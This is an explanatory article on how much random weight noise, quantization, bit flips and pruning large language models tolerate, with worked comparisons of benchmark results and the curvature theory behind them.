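# How much random noise and damage a large language model's parameters can take

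## What counts as damage to a model's parameters, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Most models that researchers download and experiment on have between one billion and several tens of billions of weights. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model uses the same ones for every question.

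A model's parameters can change after training. Companies round them so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, engineers delete some to save memory, and radiation or an unstable voltage can alter the memory cells that store them. Researchers also add random noise to learn how precisely the parameters have to be set. The effect ranges from no visible change in the model's output to gibberish, depending on the kind of damage, where it occurs and, more than one might expect, how the experimenter measures it.

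### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with almost the same layout. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and 32 such blocks. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) traced hardware errors through this model and two others, and their description is a useful guide to its parts.

The model first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, here a list of 3,072 numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a faulty output reaches the next block along with everything earlier blocks added.

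Inside a block, a normalization step first rescales each token's vector to a standard size. In the attention step that follows, three matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the match scores into proportions and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix, the output projection, transforms the mixture so it can be added to the residual stream.

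The model normalizes the vector again and passes it to the feed-forward block. The gate-projection and the up-projection each expand it, to 8,192 numbers in Phi. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate-projection's list and multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a gate value near zero shrinks the matching up-projection value to near zero. The down-projection reduces the result to 3,072 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream. After the last block, one more matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

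The feed-forward matrices hold most of a model's weights, typically over 60% in three models examined in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Damage that strikes weights at random therefore lands mostly in these matrices.

### How a computer stores a weight

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the order of magnitude, and the mantissa bits supply the digits. For example, 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³. The two common 16-bit formats are float16, which has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits (Xu, 2026, *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*). The extra exponent bits let bfloat16 represent values up to about 3 × 10³⁸, compared with 65,504 for float16. Because bfloat16 has fewer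 mantissa bits, its values are spaced more coarsely. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are 1/128 apart in bfloat16 and 1/1,024 apart in float16. Rounding alone may therefore put a bfloat16 weight off by up to 0.4% before any damage is added.

Int8 stores each weight as one of 256 whole numbers, with no exponent, and a group of weights shares a scale factor. If the factor is 0.001, a stored 23 means a weight of 0.023.

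### Four kinds of damage

Weight noise means adding random values, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, to the weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use both common recipes. With w for the original weight, z for a fresh draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ for the noise scale, they are:

- absolute noise: new weight = w + σz
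- relative noise: new weight = w + wσz

Absolute noise with σ = 0.002 typically changes a weight of 0.02 by a tenth of its size, but it changes a weight of 0.001 by twice its size. Relative noise with σ = 0.1 changes both by about a tenth of their size and leaves a weight of zero unchanged.

Quantization, or rounding to fewer bits, replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values. In the scheme of Urdshals and colleagues, the experimenter picks a limit m, sets any weight beyond ±m to the nearer limit, and spaces the permitted values evenly from −m to m. With 15 permitted values, which fit in four bits, and a limit of 0.07, the spacing is 0.01, so 0.023 becomes 0.02 and 0.15 becomes 0.07. Rounding is deterministic, but it still belongs with random damage because the plain version ignores what each weight does and its errors are scattered over the weights somewhat like noise.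 More elaborate methods use sample texts to choose the rounding that disturbs the outputs least, so their results are a poorer guide to random damage.

A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call it a soft error when the cause is temporary, such as a particle strike or voltage noise, and the hardware is undamaged. The bit error rate is the share of stored bits that flip. Wen and colleagues cite rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for error-corrected memory in data centres and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for hardware exposed to radiation. They test models at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies 128 billion bits. At a rate of 10⁻¹², about one copy in eight would contain a flip. A copy would contain about 13 flips at 10⁻¹⁰ and almost 13 million at 10⁻⁴.

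Deletion, or pruning, sets weights to zero or removes whole parts, such as attention heads or layers. Most practical methods use some criterion to choose what to remove. Magnitude pruning, for instance, removes the weights closest to zero. Urdshals and colleagues delete attention heads at random, but they retrain the model for 1,000 steps before the final measurement, so their result shows how well the model recovers. Tests of what the damaged model can still do have to be run before any repair.

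A model's tolerance of random damage is not evidence that it can tolerate an attack. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, searched for the most harmful parameter change of a given overall size, and the models lost every tested ability at the smallest step tried.

### Damage that stays and errors that pass

An error in a stored weight affects every later computation that uses that weight, for every user, until someone reloads the weights. An error in a single calculation corrupts one activation (an intermediate value the model computes on the way to an answer) but leaves the weights intact for the next calculation.

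Huang and colleagues simulated faults by flipping one bit per trial, either in a stored weight or in an activation. On HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs, their three models averaged 42.4% without faults. A temporary error while the model read the prompt lowered the average to 40.2%, and an error in a weight lowered it to 38.2%. A program takes many tokens to write, and the faulty weight is used to compute each of them.

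Passing errors can do more harm than weight errors, though. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a passing error during the computation of the first answer token lowered the average score from 83.7% to 79.5%, whereas a weight error at the same moment lowered it only to 83.1%. The first token is the whole answer on BoolQ, so when an error occurs matters more than how long it lasts.

McCourt and Fiete (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, study a different problem, in which models are trained and run on hardware that makes arithmetic errors. These models have had the chance to adapt to the errors during training, unlike an ordinary model whose stored weights are damaged afterwards.

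### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

The most direct measure is how well the model predicts each next token in a known text. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, and researchers average it over many tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that average loss, and lower values of both are better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens.

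Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is the share answered correctly. The evaluator either compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options or has the model write the letter of its choice. Guessing among four options scores about 25%. Tests of generated answers require the model to write out a solution. A script then extracts the final number or runs the program against a set of checks, and marks the answer right or wrong.

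These measures can give conflicting results for the same damage. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.80 and noise lowers it to 0.55. The loss on this token rises sharply, from 0.22 to 0.60. But the other tokens share the remaining 0.45, so the right token is still the most probable, and a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer as before. Now suppose the right token has a probability of 0.41 and another token has 0.40, and noise swaps the two probabilities. The loss rises only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.92, but the model now picks the wrong token.

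Whether the top token changes depends on the margin between the two leading tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 damaged or compressed copies of 19 models and measured how often the top token changed. This frequency closely followed the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities, and the median ratio of the two was 1.05. The relationship holds only for averages over many tokens. In the first example above, the total variation is at least 0.25, yet the top token stays the same.

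The choice of measure can determine whether performance appears to stay flat or change gradually as noise increases. Chen and colleagues found that scores on generated answers stayed flat over a range of noise, which they call a basin, while likelihood-based scores changed smoothly. Peng and colleagues had reported in 2024 that performance declines gradually under noise, and Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the earlier paper's use of likelihood. That explanation seems right, though limited. It also means that a flat score does not show that the model is unchanged.

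Perplexity is an average, so it can hide changes that cancel out. If the right token's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in one place and rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in another, perplexity stays at exactly 2.5. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes this point about compressed models and recommends also reporting the KL divergence, which compares the damaged model's probabilities with the original's at every token. It is zero only if the two models agree throughout, so gains in one place cannot cancel losses in another. In an experiment in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), six models under increasing noise kept their accuracy as long as the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Beyond that, accuracy fell roughly linearly.

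Larger divergences are harder to interpret, because models that diverge equally from the original can differ widely in accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence of 0.10 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One had lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8.

Perplexity also does not translate into accuracy at a fixed rate. Xu, who compressed models by replacing their matrices with simpler approximations, found a correlation between the two of 0.77 on one benchmark and only 0.20 on another. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23% on questions that the model had to answer from memory. The rounding affected activations, not weights, so these figures are weak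 evidence of how robust weights are. But they show that perplexity can miss the loss of rarely seen facts, which make up a small part of running text and so barely affect the average.

Scores on generated answers also lose information. Wen and colleagues sort the failures they saw into nonsense tokens, drift into another language, faulty reasoning in fluent prose, and answers that break off early. All four count as zero, although a user would notice nonsense tokens at once and might never notice the faulty reasoning.

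### What a fair test needs

A single random draw is weak evidence of how damage affects a model, and the number of draws needed depends on the type of damage. Noise added to all the weights at once tends to average out, and Chen and colleagues saw nearly identical results from different draws. Results from a few bit flips can vary much more, because a flip in an exponent bit can change a weight by orders of magnitude while most flips barely change it. Wen and colleagues average ten trials per setting, and Huang and colleagues repeat each injection ten times per question. If one draw in a hundred ruins a model, ten draws have about a 90% chance of missing it. Some models do contain a few individual weights, known as super weights, whose removal makes the output collapse.

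Measuring the effect of damage requires keeping everything else the same. Huang and colleagues always take the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer unless the fault changes it. Felicio also feeds the original and the damaged copy identical preceding text, because a single changed token would otherwise alter everything after it. Even then, coarse number formats can distort the measurement. In bfloat16, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of 1.16% of steps, and these ties accounted for most of the changes at very small noise levels.

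The undamaged model must also be good at the task. On XCOPA, a two-choice test that includes languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, the three models Huang and colleagues tested averaged 55.7% before any fault, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Faults hardly lowered the score because it was already near chance, so the small drop doesn't show that the models are robust.

Finally, comparing noise results across models requires knowing the noise formula, the value of σ and the typical size of the weights. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that their results for absolute noise partly reflect changes in the size of the weights during training, a complication that relative noise largely avoids. Chen and colleagues state that the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, holds steady up to a noise scale of 0.001. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim that more than 90% of random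 directions leave that score unchanged at 0.01. These two figures are hard to reconcile if both use the same scale.

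## How much random noise can be added to the weights before performance falls?

Language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters keep nearly all of their benchmark scores when the noise is about 5% of the size of a typical weight. They get clearly worse between 10% and 20%, and can no longer write working programs at 25–30%. These figures come from a few experiments that define noise in different ways, so comparing them requires a common scale.

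### Converting between noise definitions

Noise with a σ of 0.1 is moderate if it is relative (w + wσz) but destructive if it is absolute (w + σz). Dividing the root mean square (RMS, the square root of the average squared value) of the changes by the RMS of the weights puts both kinds on the same scale. This ratio is σ for relative noise and σ divided by the RMS of the weights for absolute noise. For example, if the weights have an RMS of 0.02, absolute noise with a σ of 0.003 has a ratio of 0.003/0.02, or 15%.

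The ratio works as a common scale because each output of a matrix is a sum of weights times inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . Absolute noise adds an error to this sum with variance σ²(x₁² + x₂² + …), and relative noise adds one with variance σ²(w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …). If the size of an input is unrelated to the size of the weight it multiplies, the squared weights average out, and equal ratios give errors of equal variance. Where very large inputs multiply very small weights, absolute noise does more harm than relative noise of the same ratio.

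Converting absolute noise to a percentage is uncertain mainly because the RMS of the weights differs between models and between the matrices of one model. The percentages below assume an RMS of 0.02, which is a common standard deviation for weights at the start of training and about the right order of magnitude for a trained model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The converted percentages could easily be off by a factor of two.

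### Scores under increasing absolute noise

Chen and colleagues ran their main sweep on the chat versions of three models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba and Mistral-8B-2410 from Mistral. For each curve, they drew one random value per weight, multiplied all the values by a steadily larger σ and reran the benchmark at each step. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects; mathematics with GSM8K; coding with HumanEval; and safety with AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

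Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.76 on general knowledge and 0.84 on mathematics, and neither score changed until the noise exceeded 0.0015, or about 7.5% of a typical weight. Its safety score stayed at a perfect 1.00 up to 0.001, or about 5%. Its coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.89 at 0.001, 0.86 at 0.002, 0.80 at 0.003 and 0.74 at 0.004. It then fell sharply, to 0.45 at 0.005, 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006.

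The paper describes scores inside the basin as "literally unchanged", which is too strong for coding. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a drop from 0.88 to 0.86 means about three more failed programs and could be chance. A drop from 0.88 to 0.80 means about 13 more. As noise increases, the coding score seems to fall gradually well before it falls sharply.

The width of the basin depends on the ability and the model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin is about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin is narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin is much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. Chen and colleagues rescaled each benchmark's curve to run from its best score to its worst, so these comparisons show how much noise it takes for an ability to decline, but not how many points it loses.

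Harder tasks tend to have narrower basins. Chen and colleagues found a narrower one for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than for MMLU. Similarly, in three models that also take images, reading text in a picture survived more noise than interpreting charts, answering university-level questions or refusing harmful requests. They explain this by proposing that the first and longest stage of training creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and later stages create narrower ones for specialized skills. But specialized skills also tend to need longer or more exact answers, so noise may spoil them more easily. One wrong character can break a program, whereas a multiple-choice answer may be a single letter. The sweeps don't distinguish between these two explanations.

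Noise at these levels moves the weights a long way in total. With d weights, the distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) is very close to σ√d, or about 251 for σ = 0.003 and 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 26 between Alibaba's base version of Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version, and about 3 after further training on a small set of instructions. Noise that lowers the model's coding score by a tenth therefore moves the weights almost ten times as far as the training that turned it into a chat model.

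Distance alone is a poor measure of harm, though. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, report a pruned copy of Qwen2.5-14B at a distance of 464 from the original, about as far as absolute noise of 0.004 would move it. Its MMLU score fell only from 0.788 to 0.764. The pruning method chose which weights to remove, so this result doesn't measure tolerance to random noise.

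### How many random directions are flat?

A curve along one random direction may not be typical, so Chen and colleagues estimated the share of all random directions that leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B exactly unchanged. They used 100,000 samples and the Clopper–Pearson method, which turns a count of successes into a lower limit on the true share. They report, at 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions leave the score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01, and more than 65% do at 0.02.

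The figure for 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the sweep, in which the same model wrote no working programs at 0.006. A misplaced decimal point would explain this. The main text gives 0.003 as the basin size for safety, while the appendix gives 0.03 for what appears to be the same choice. The appendix also says the test for flat directions covered noise from 0 to 0.003. With the reported scales divided by ten, more than 90% of directions are flat at 0.001 and more than 65% at 0.002. That fits the sweep, in which the safety score held steady up to 0.001.

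On this reading, noise of about 5% doesn't change safety in at least nine random draws out of ten, and noise of about 10% may change it in up to a third of them. The test is strict, because a direction fails if even one verdict changes. The average safety score is less sensitive and stays above 0.9 at 0.003, or about 15% noise. These results cover only one model and one benchmark.

### Sweeps with noise scaled to the weights

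Two papers from 2026 scale the noise to the weights, so their results need no assumption about typical weight size. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) tests a quick way to predict benchmark scores, partly on deliberately damaged models. These were two noisy versions of a partly trained OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.1 or 0.2 times the RMS of each parameter. "Parameter" here presumably means a whole matrix, as it does in common programming libraries, because the RMS of a single number is just its size. If so, the noise has the same standard deviation for every weight in a matrix, but that standard deviation varies between matrices.

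The original model scored 0.498 on six pooled benchmarks. The score fell to 0.459 at 10% noise and to 0.292 at 20%. Every question counts equally in this average, and about 14,000 of the roughly 17,500 questions come from MMLU. A model that guessed on MMLU and got every other question wrong would still score about 0.20, so the raw score understates the damage at 20% noise. The model lost about 13% of its score above that baseline at 10% noise and about 70% at 20%.

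Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, study noise because it affects analogue chips. These chips store each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell and compute with it in place, which saves energy but makes every weight slightly wrong. Feng and colleagues measured the errors on their own chips and fitted a model in which the error in a weight w has standard deviation k|w| + b, a mixture of relative and absolute noise. Their computer simulations drop the constant b, so the noise is purely relative. They draw one set of errors and keep it for the whole benchmark to simulate permanent damage. They add no noise to the table of token vectors or the final output matrix.

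When the attention and feed-forward matrices ran on the chips at an effective noise level of 15%, Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score fell from 0.748 to 0.512. This loss of almost a third is far too large to be sampling error. Feng and colleagues estimate that the model loses 2% of its score at only 3% noise, but they call their thresholds provisional, and 2% of 0.748 is 1.5 percentage points, not much more than the sampling error on 1,319 questions.

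They also compared two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two diffusion language models of similar size. A diffusion language model starts from masked text and fills it in over several rounds, so it can leave uncertain words until it has filled in more of the text. Without noise, the ordinary models scored higher on average across eight benchmarks. At 10% noise they no longer had a lead, and at 30% they scored 0.20 to 0.45 lower on every benchmark.

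### Why likelihood has no plateau

Loss begins to rise with the smallest noise. Chen and colleagues measured it for a 127-million-parameter model with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its loss was 3.05 without noise, 3.07 at absolute noise of 0.005, 3.13 at 0.010, 3.29 at 0.015 and 3.68 at 0.020. Doubling the noise from 0.005 to 0.010 quadrupled the increase in loss, from 0.02 to 0.08. Theory predicts this for small noise because random changes push each weight up as often as down, so effects proportional to the noise size, σ, cancel on average and the largest that remain are proportional to σ². Loss therefore rises slowly at first and then faster, with no sudden threshold.

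The measured noise tolerance depends on how large a rise in loss counts as a fall in performance. Interpolation between the measurements puts the rise in this model's loss at 0.05 for noise of about 0.0075 and at 0.5 for noise of about 0.018. Urdshals and colleagues use a rise of 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by 1.65, for their main comparison. A limit of 0.05 would give less than half the tolerance for the same model.

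Scores on generated answers don't reflect small changes in the model's probabilities as long as the most probable token stays the same. Even when a token changes, the grader may accept the new text. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, first without noise and then with nine different draws of noise. The model always took the most probable token, so only the noise could change the answer. The wording varied, and one copy added an offer to explain good security practice, but every copy refused. Chen and colleagues conclude that the basin reflects stable meaning and not only unchanged tokens. The example supports this conclusion, though grading also hides changes in the answers, since many different texts count as a refusal.

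The sharp drop in performance at the edge of the basin probably has to do with the length of the answers. Suppose each token has a small, independent chance p of containing an error that ruins the answer. The chance that a 200-token answer has no such error is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 98% if p is 0.0001, 82% if p is 0.001 and 13% if p is 0.01. So as the error rate per token rises smoothly, scores can stay almost unchanged for a while and then collapse. Real errors are not independent, and a model can sometimes recover from a bad token, so this calculation is only a sketch.

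The comparison with diffusion models supports this explanation. Each token an ordinary model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake affects everything after it. At 15% noise, Llama-3-8B lost 31.6% of its GSM8K score, while the diffusion model LLaDA-8B lost 10.5%. These two models differ in other ways besides how they write, but Feng and colleagues also ran a controlled test on small diffusion models. They forced the model to commit to a token either at the start or eight rounds later, with the same prompt and noise. Waiting reduced the mismatch afterwards from 0.835 to 0.265 in a model with 45 million parameters, and from 0.85 to 0.30 in one with 125 million. This improvement cannot come from independent errors averaging out over the rounds, because the noise stayed fixed and redrawing it each round brought no consistent benefit.

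Evidence also suggests that the lead of the top token matters. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) measures how much noise raises the loss by 0.05 or 0.1 in 72 models with 30 to 600 million parameters. It also computes each model's margin-to-spread ratio, which is the top token's lead on correctly predicted tokens divided by a measure of spread. Models with higher ratios tolerated more noise, with a rank correlation of 0.83 at both thresholds. The paper measured tolerance by loss, so this result does not by itself explain the plateau in scores.

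### Are quantized models more tolerant?

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, added noise to twelve models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters and had them write short Python programs. They compared full-precision models with 8-bit and 4-bit copies at five levels of absolute noise (0.0001, 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01). They also tried uniform noise, in which every value between −σ and σ is equally likely, and found a similar pattern. Uniform noise is a milder test at the same σ because its standard deviation is only 58% of σ.

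At noise levels below 0.001, or about 5% of a typical weight, precision made little difference. From 0.001 to 0.005, the quantized copies began to outperform the full-precision models. From 0.005, the full-precision models collapsed, while many quantized copies, especially the 8-bit ones, still wrote working programs. However, the full-precision CodeGen-2B tolerated more noise than its quantized copy, and both versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell to nearly zero at 0.01. Without noise, quantization lowered performance by an average of 0.36% at 8 bits and 1.19% at 4 bits. Fang and colleagues conclude that quantization generally makes models more resistant to weight noise.

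That conclusion is doubtful because the two kinds of model may not have received the same noise. Fang and colleagues say they perturbed only "gradient-related parameters", meaning those that further training could adjust. The software they used stores quantized weights as whole numbers, which cannot have gradients in PyTorch, the library they used for the test. If their code skipped these weights, the large matrices of the quantized copies received no noise, and only the parts that remain in floating point, such as the table of token vectors, did. The quantized copies would then look robust because most of their weights were unchanged.

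Their explanation does not fit the results well. They suggest that the gaps between permitted values protect a model from small changes. Rounding can absorb noise only if it happens after the noise is added and the noise is smaller than the gaps. In a group of weights whose largest is 0.127, the permitted 8-bit values are 0.001 apart, so noise of 0.003 would typically move a weight by several steps. The gaps in 4-bit storage are more than ten times as wide and would absorb much more noise, yet the 8-bit copies tolerated noise best.

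A fairer test would convert the quantized weights back to a full-precision format and then add the same noise to both models. The quantized model should perform slightly worse, since it already contains rounding errors. The squares of independent errors add, so a rounding error of 10% and noise of 15% make a total error of about 18%. For now, only the full-precision results of Fang and colleagues, not their comparison with quantized models, are useful evidence of noise tolerance.

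### The results on one scale

The table lists the main results in order of noise size relative to a typical weight. Percentages marked ≈ are converted from absolute noise, assuming the weights have an RMS of 0.02.

| Noise | Definition and σ | Model and task | Score without noise → with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | relative, 0.03 | Llama-3-8B, mathematics (Feng and colleagues) | 2% of the score lost |
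| ≈5% | absolute, 0.001 | Qwen2.5-7B, safety (Chen and colleagues) | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| ≈7.5% | absolute, 0.0015 | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Chen and colleagues) | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| ≈7.5% | absolute, 0.0015 | Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge (Chen and colleagues) | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| 10% | scaled to RMS, 0.1 | OLMo3-7B, six benchmarks (Liu and colleagues) | 0.498 → 0.459 |
| 15% | relative, 0.15 | Llama-3-8B, mathematics (Feng and colleagues) | 0.748 → 0.512 |
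| ≈15% | absolute, 0.003 | Qwen2.5-7B, coding (Chen and colleagues) | 0.88 → 0.80 |
| 20% | scaled to RMS, 0.2 | OLMo3-7B, six benchmarks (Liu and colleagues) | 0.498 → 0.292 |
| ≈25% | absolute, 0.005 | Qwen2.5-7B, coding (Chen and colleagues) | 0.88 → 0.45 |
| ≈25% | absolute, 0.005 | Full-precision code models (Fang and colleagues) | collapse in most |
| ≈30% | absolute, 0.006 | Qwen2.5-7B, coding (Chen and colleagues) | 0.88 → 0 |
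| ≈50% | absolute, 0.01 | Llama-3.1-8B, coding (Fang and colleagues) | almost 0 |

The results agree fairly well on how much noise makes models fail, but less well on how much starts the decline. OLMo3-7B's performance had already fallen at 10% noise, whereas Qwen2.5-7B showed no change in general knowledge at about 7.5%. Liu and colleagues' scoring method probably accounts for part of this difference. They sample eight answers to each question and take the share that are right, so the score drops when the right answer becomes less probable, even if it is still the most probable one. A model that always picks the most probable token would still get full marks in that case. Sampling therefore removes some of the tolerance to noise that creates the plateau. OLMo3-7B was also only partly trained, and its pooled score includes harder mathematics and reasoning tasks.

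At 15% noise, Llama-3-8B lost almost a third of its mathematics score, but Qwen2.5-7B lost only a tenth of its coding score, even though coding is among its more fragile abilities. The two models may differ in tolerance. The difference could also come partly from converting Qwen's absolute noise of 0.003 to a percentage. If Qwen's weights have an RMS of 0.03, that noise is 10%, not 15%, which would explain some of its smaller loss. The Llama figure also comes from real chips, whose errors are not purely relative.

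Small models can appear to tolerate more noise than large ones when the measures differ. Feng and colleagues report that an ordinary model with 125 million parameters reaches its 2% threshold at 28% noise, while Llama-3-8B reaches its threshold at 3%. But the threshold is a 2% rise in loss for the small model and a 2% fall in the share of mathematics problems solved for the large one. These are not comparable, because a small rise in loss can go with a much larger drop in correct multi-step solutions. When Chen and colleagues applied the same benchmarks to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the larger models had wider basins.

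The small models also allow a rough check on the assumed RMS weight of 0.02. Relative noise of 15% raised the loss of Feng and colleagues' 125-million-parameter model by 0.024, and absolute noise of 0.005 raised the loss of Chen and colleagues' 127-million-parameter model by 0.02. If the two models are about equally tolerant of noise, 0.005 is about 15% of a typical weight, so the RMS weight is a little over 0.03. The assumption therefore seems to be of the right order, although larger models may well differ.

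## Why does most random noise do so little?

Random noise does little harm because the loss is sensitive to weight changes in relatively few directions, while noise is spread almost evenly over all directions. A model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion independent directions, so only a tiny part of the noise falls in the harmful ones. Errors also partly cancel when a matrix multiplication adds up thousands of slightly wrong products, though this helps less than one might expect.

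### The average rise in loss

For small noise, the loss rises with the square of the noise size. A short derivation also shows how large the rise is. Write L(w) for the loss at the trained weights w, and suppose that noise changes weight i by a small amount δᵢ. A Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value from its slopes and curvatures at a nearby point, gives

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

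Here gᵢ is the slope for weight i, or how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Hᵢⱼ is how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases. The full table of Hᵢⱼ values is the Hessian, and its diagonal entries, Hᵢᵢ, are the curvatures for single weights. If the slope is zero, a large positive curvature means the loss rises steeply whichever way the weight moves.

Absolute noise sets δᵢ = σzᵢ, where each zᵢ is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slope terms cancel on average because zᵢ is positive as often as negative. The terms for two different weights cancel as well, because the product zᵢzⱼ also has mean 0. Only the terms with i = j remain, and the mean of zᵢ² is 1. Therefore

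average rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …) = (σ²/2) × trace of H

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all weights, and σ² is the average squared change in a weight. The factor ½ appears because curvature adds slope gradually, so the average slope it adds over a move is half the final amount. For relative noise, each curvature is multiplied by the square of its weight, so the sum becomes w₁²H₁₁ + w₂²H₂₂ + … . Terms with three factors of z also average to zero, so the first correction to the formula is proportional to σ⁴.

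The slope terms cancel only over many draws. In a single draw they could raise or lower the loss, but they seem to be small in a trained model. Chen and colleagues tried both adding noise to the weights and subtracting the same noise, and the benchmark scores were nearly the same. If the slope were strong, one would have scored better than the other.

Weights interact strongly, but the effects of these interactions cancel on average when the noise in each weight is independent. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, computed how the slopes in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model change when all the weights move in a random direction. They then repeated the calculation for each layer, moving only that layer's weights. The results differed by 94% on average, so most of the change in a layer's slopes came from weights in other layers. Coordinated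 changes to many weights can make the effects of these interactions add up.

With this formula, a noise test can measure total curvature. In the GPT-2-sized model of Chen and colleagues, noise of 0.010 raised the loss by 0.08. Solving 0.08 = (0.010²/2) × trace gives a trace, or total curvature, of about 1,600. The average across the model's 127 million weights is only 0.000013.

### Random directions and the worst direction

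The average curvature can be small even when a few curvatures are very large. Any Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are weights, along which the loss curves independently. The curvatures along these directions are the Hessian's eigenvalues, and they add up to the trace. Random noise typically moves the weights by about σ along each direction.

Suppose a model has a million weights, with a curvature of 10,000 in one direction and 0.001 in each of the other 999,999. The total curvature is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. With σ = 0.001, random noise raises the loss by ½ × 0.001² × 11,000 = 0.0055 on average. The length of this noise (σ√d for d weights) is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Moving the same distance along the sharpest direction would raise the loss by ½ × 10,000 × 1² = 5,000, or about 900,000 times as much.

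The formula would fail long before the loss reached 5,000, so it is easier to compare distances. A move of about 0.001 along the sharpest direction does as much harm as random noise with a length of 1.

The ratio of the worst harm to the harm from random noise is the largest eigenvalue divided by the average one. In the 127-million-parameter model, the average is so low that a direction with a curvature of only 10 would be almost 800,000 times as sensitive as a random one. The 10 is a hypothetical value, because nobody has published that model's largest eigenvalue.

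Real networks seem to have very uneven curvature. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) summarizes earlier studies of large neural networks, which typically found many eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers. Language models are harder to examine because a Hessian for a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), directly measuring even the largest eigenvalue of these models takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The paper instead tracks a substitute that is easier to compute, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

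Granziol and Juarev estimate how the Hessian's eigenvalues are distributed without storing the Hessian. They take a small step from the weights in one direction and another in the opposite direction, then use the difference between the loss's slopes at the two points to measure how the loss curves. They repeat this to build up the estimate. They found isolated large eigenvalues in the 160-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open research models. But the result depends on the step size. In the smaller model, the outliers were clear for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001 but not for steps of 0.00001 or 0.01.

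Granziol and Juarev also examined OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion parameters and found large negative eigenvalues. The loss curves downwards along the corresponding directions, so the trained weights are not at a minimum. They call this measurement only indicative, because it used passages of only 64 tokens and ten rounds of the method. Negative curvature reduces the trace, but the formula for the average rise in loss still holds because it doesn't assume the weights are at a minimum.

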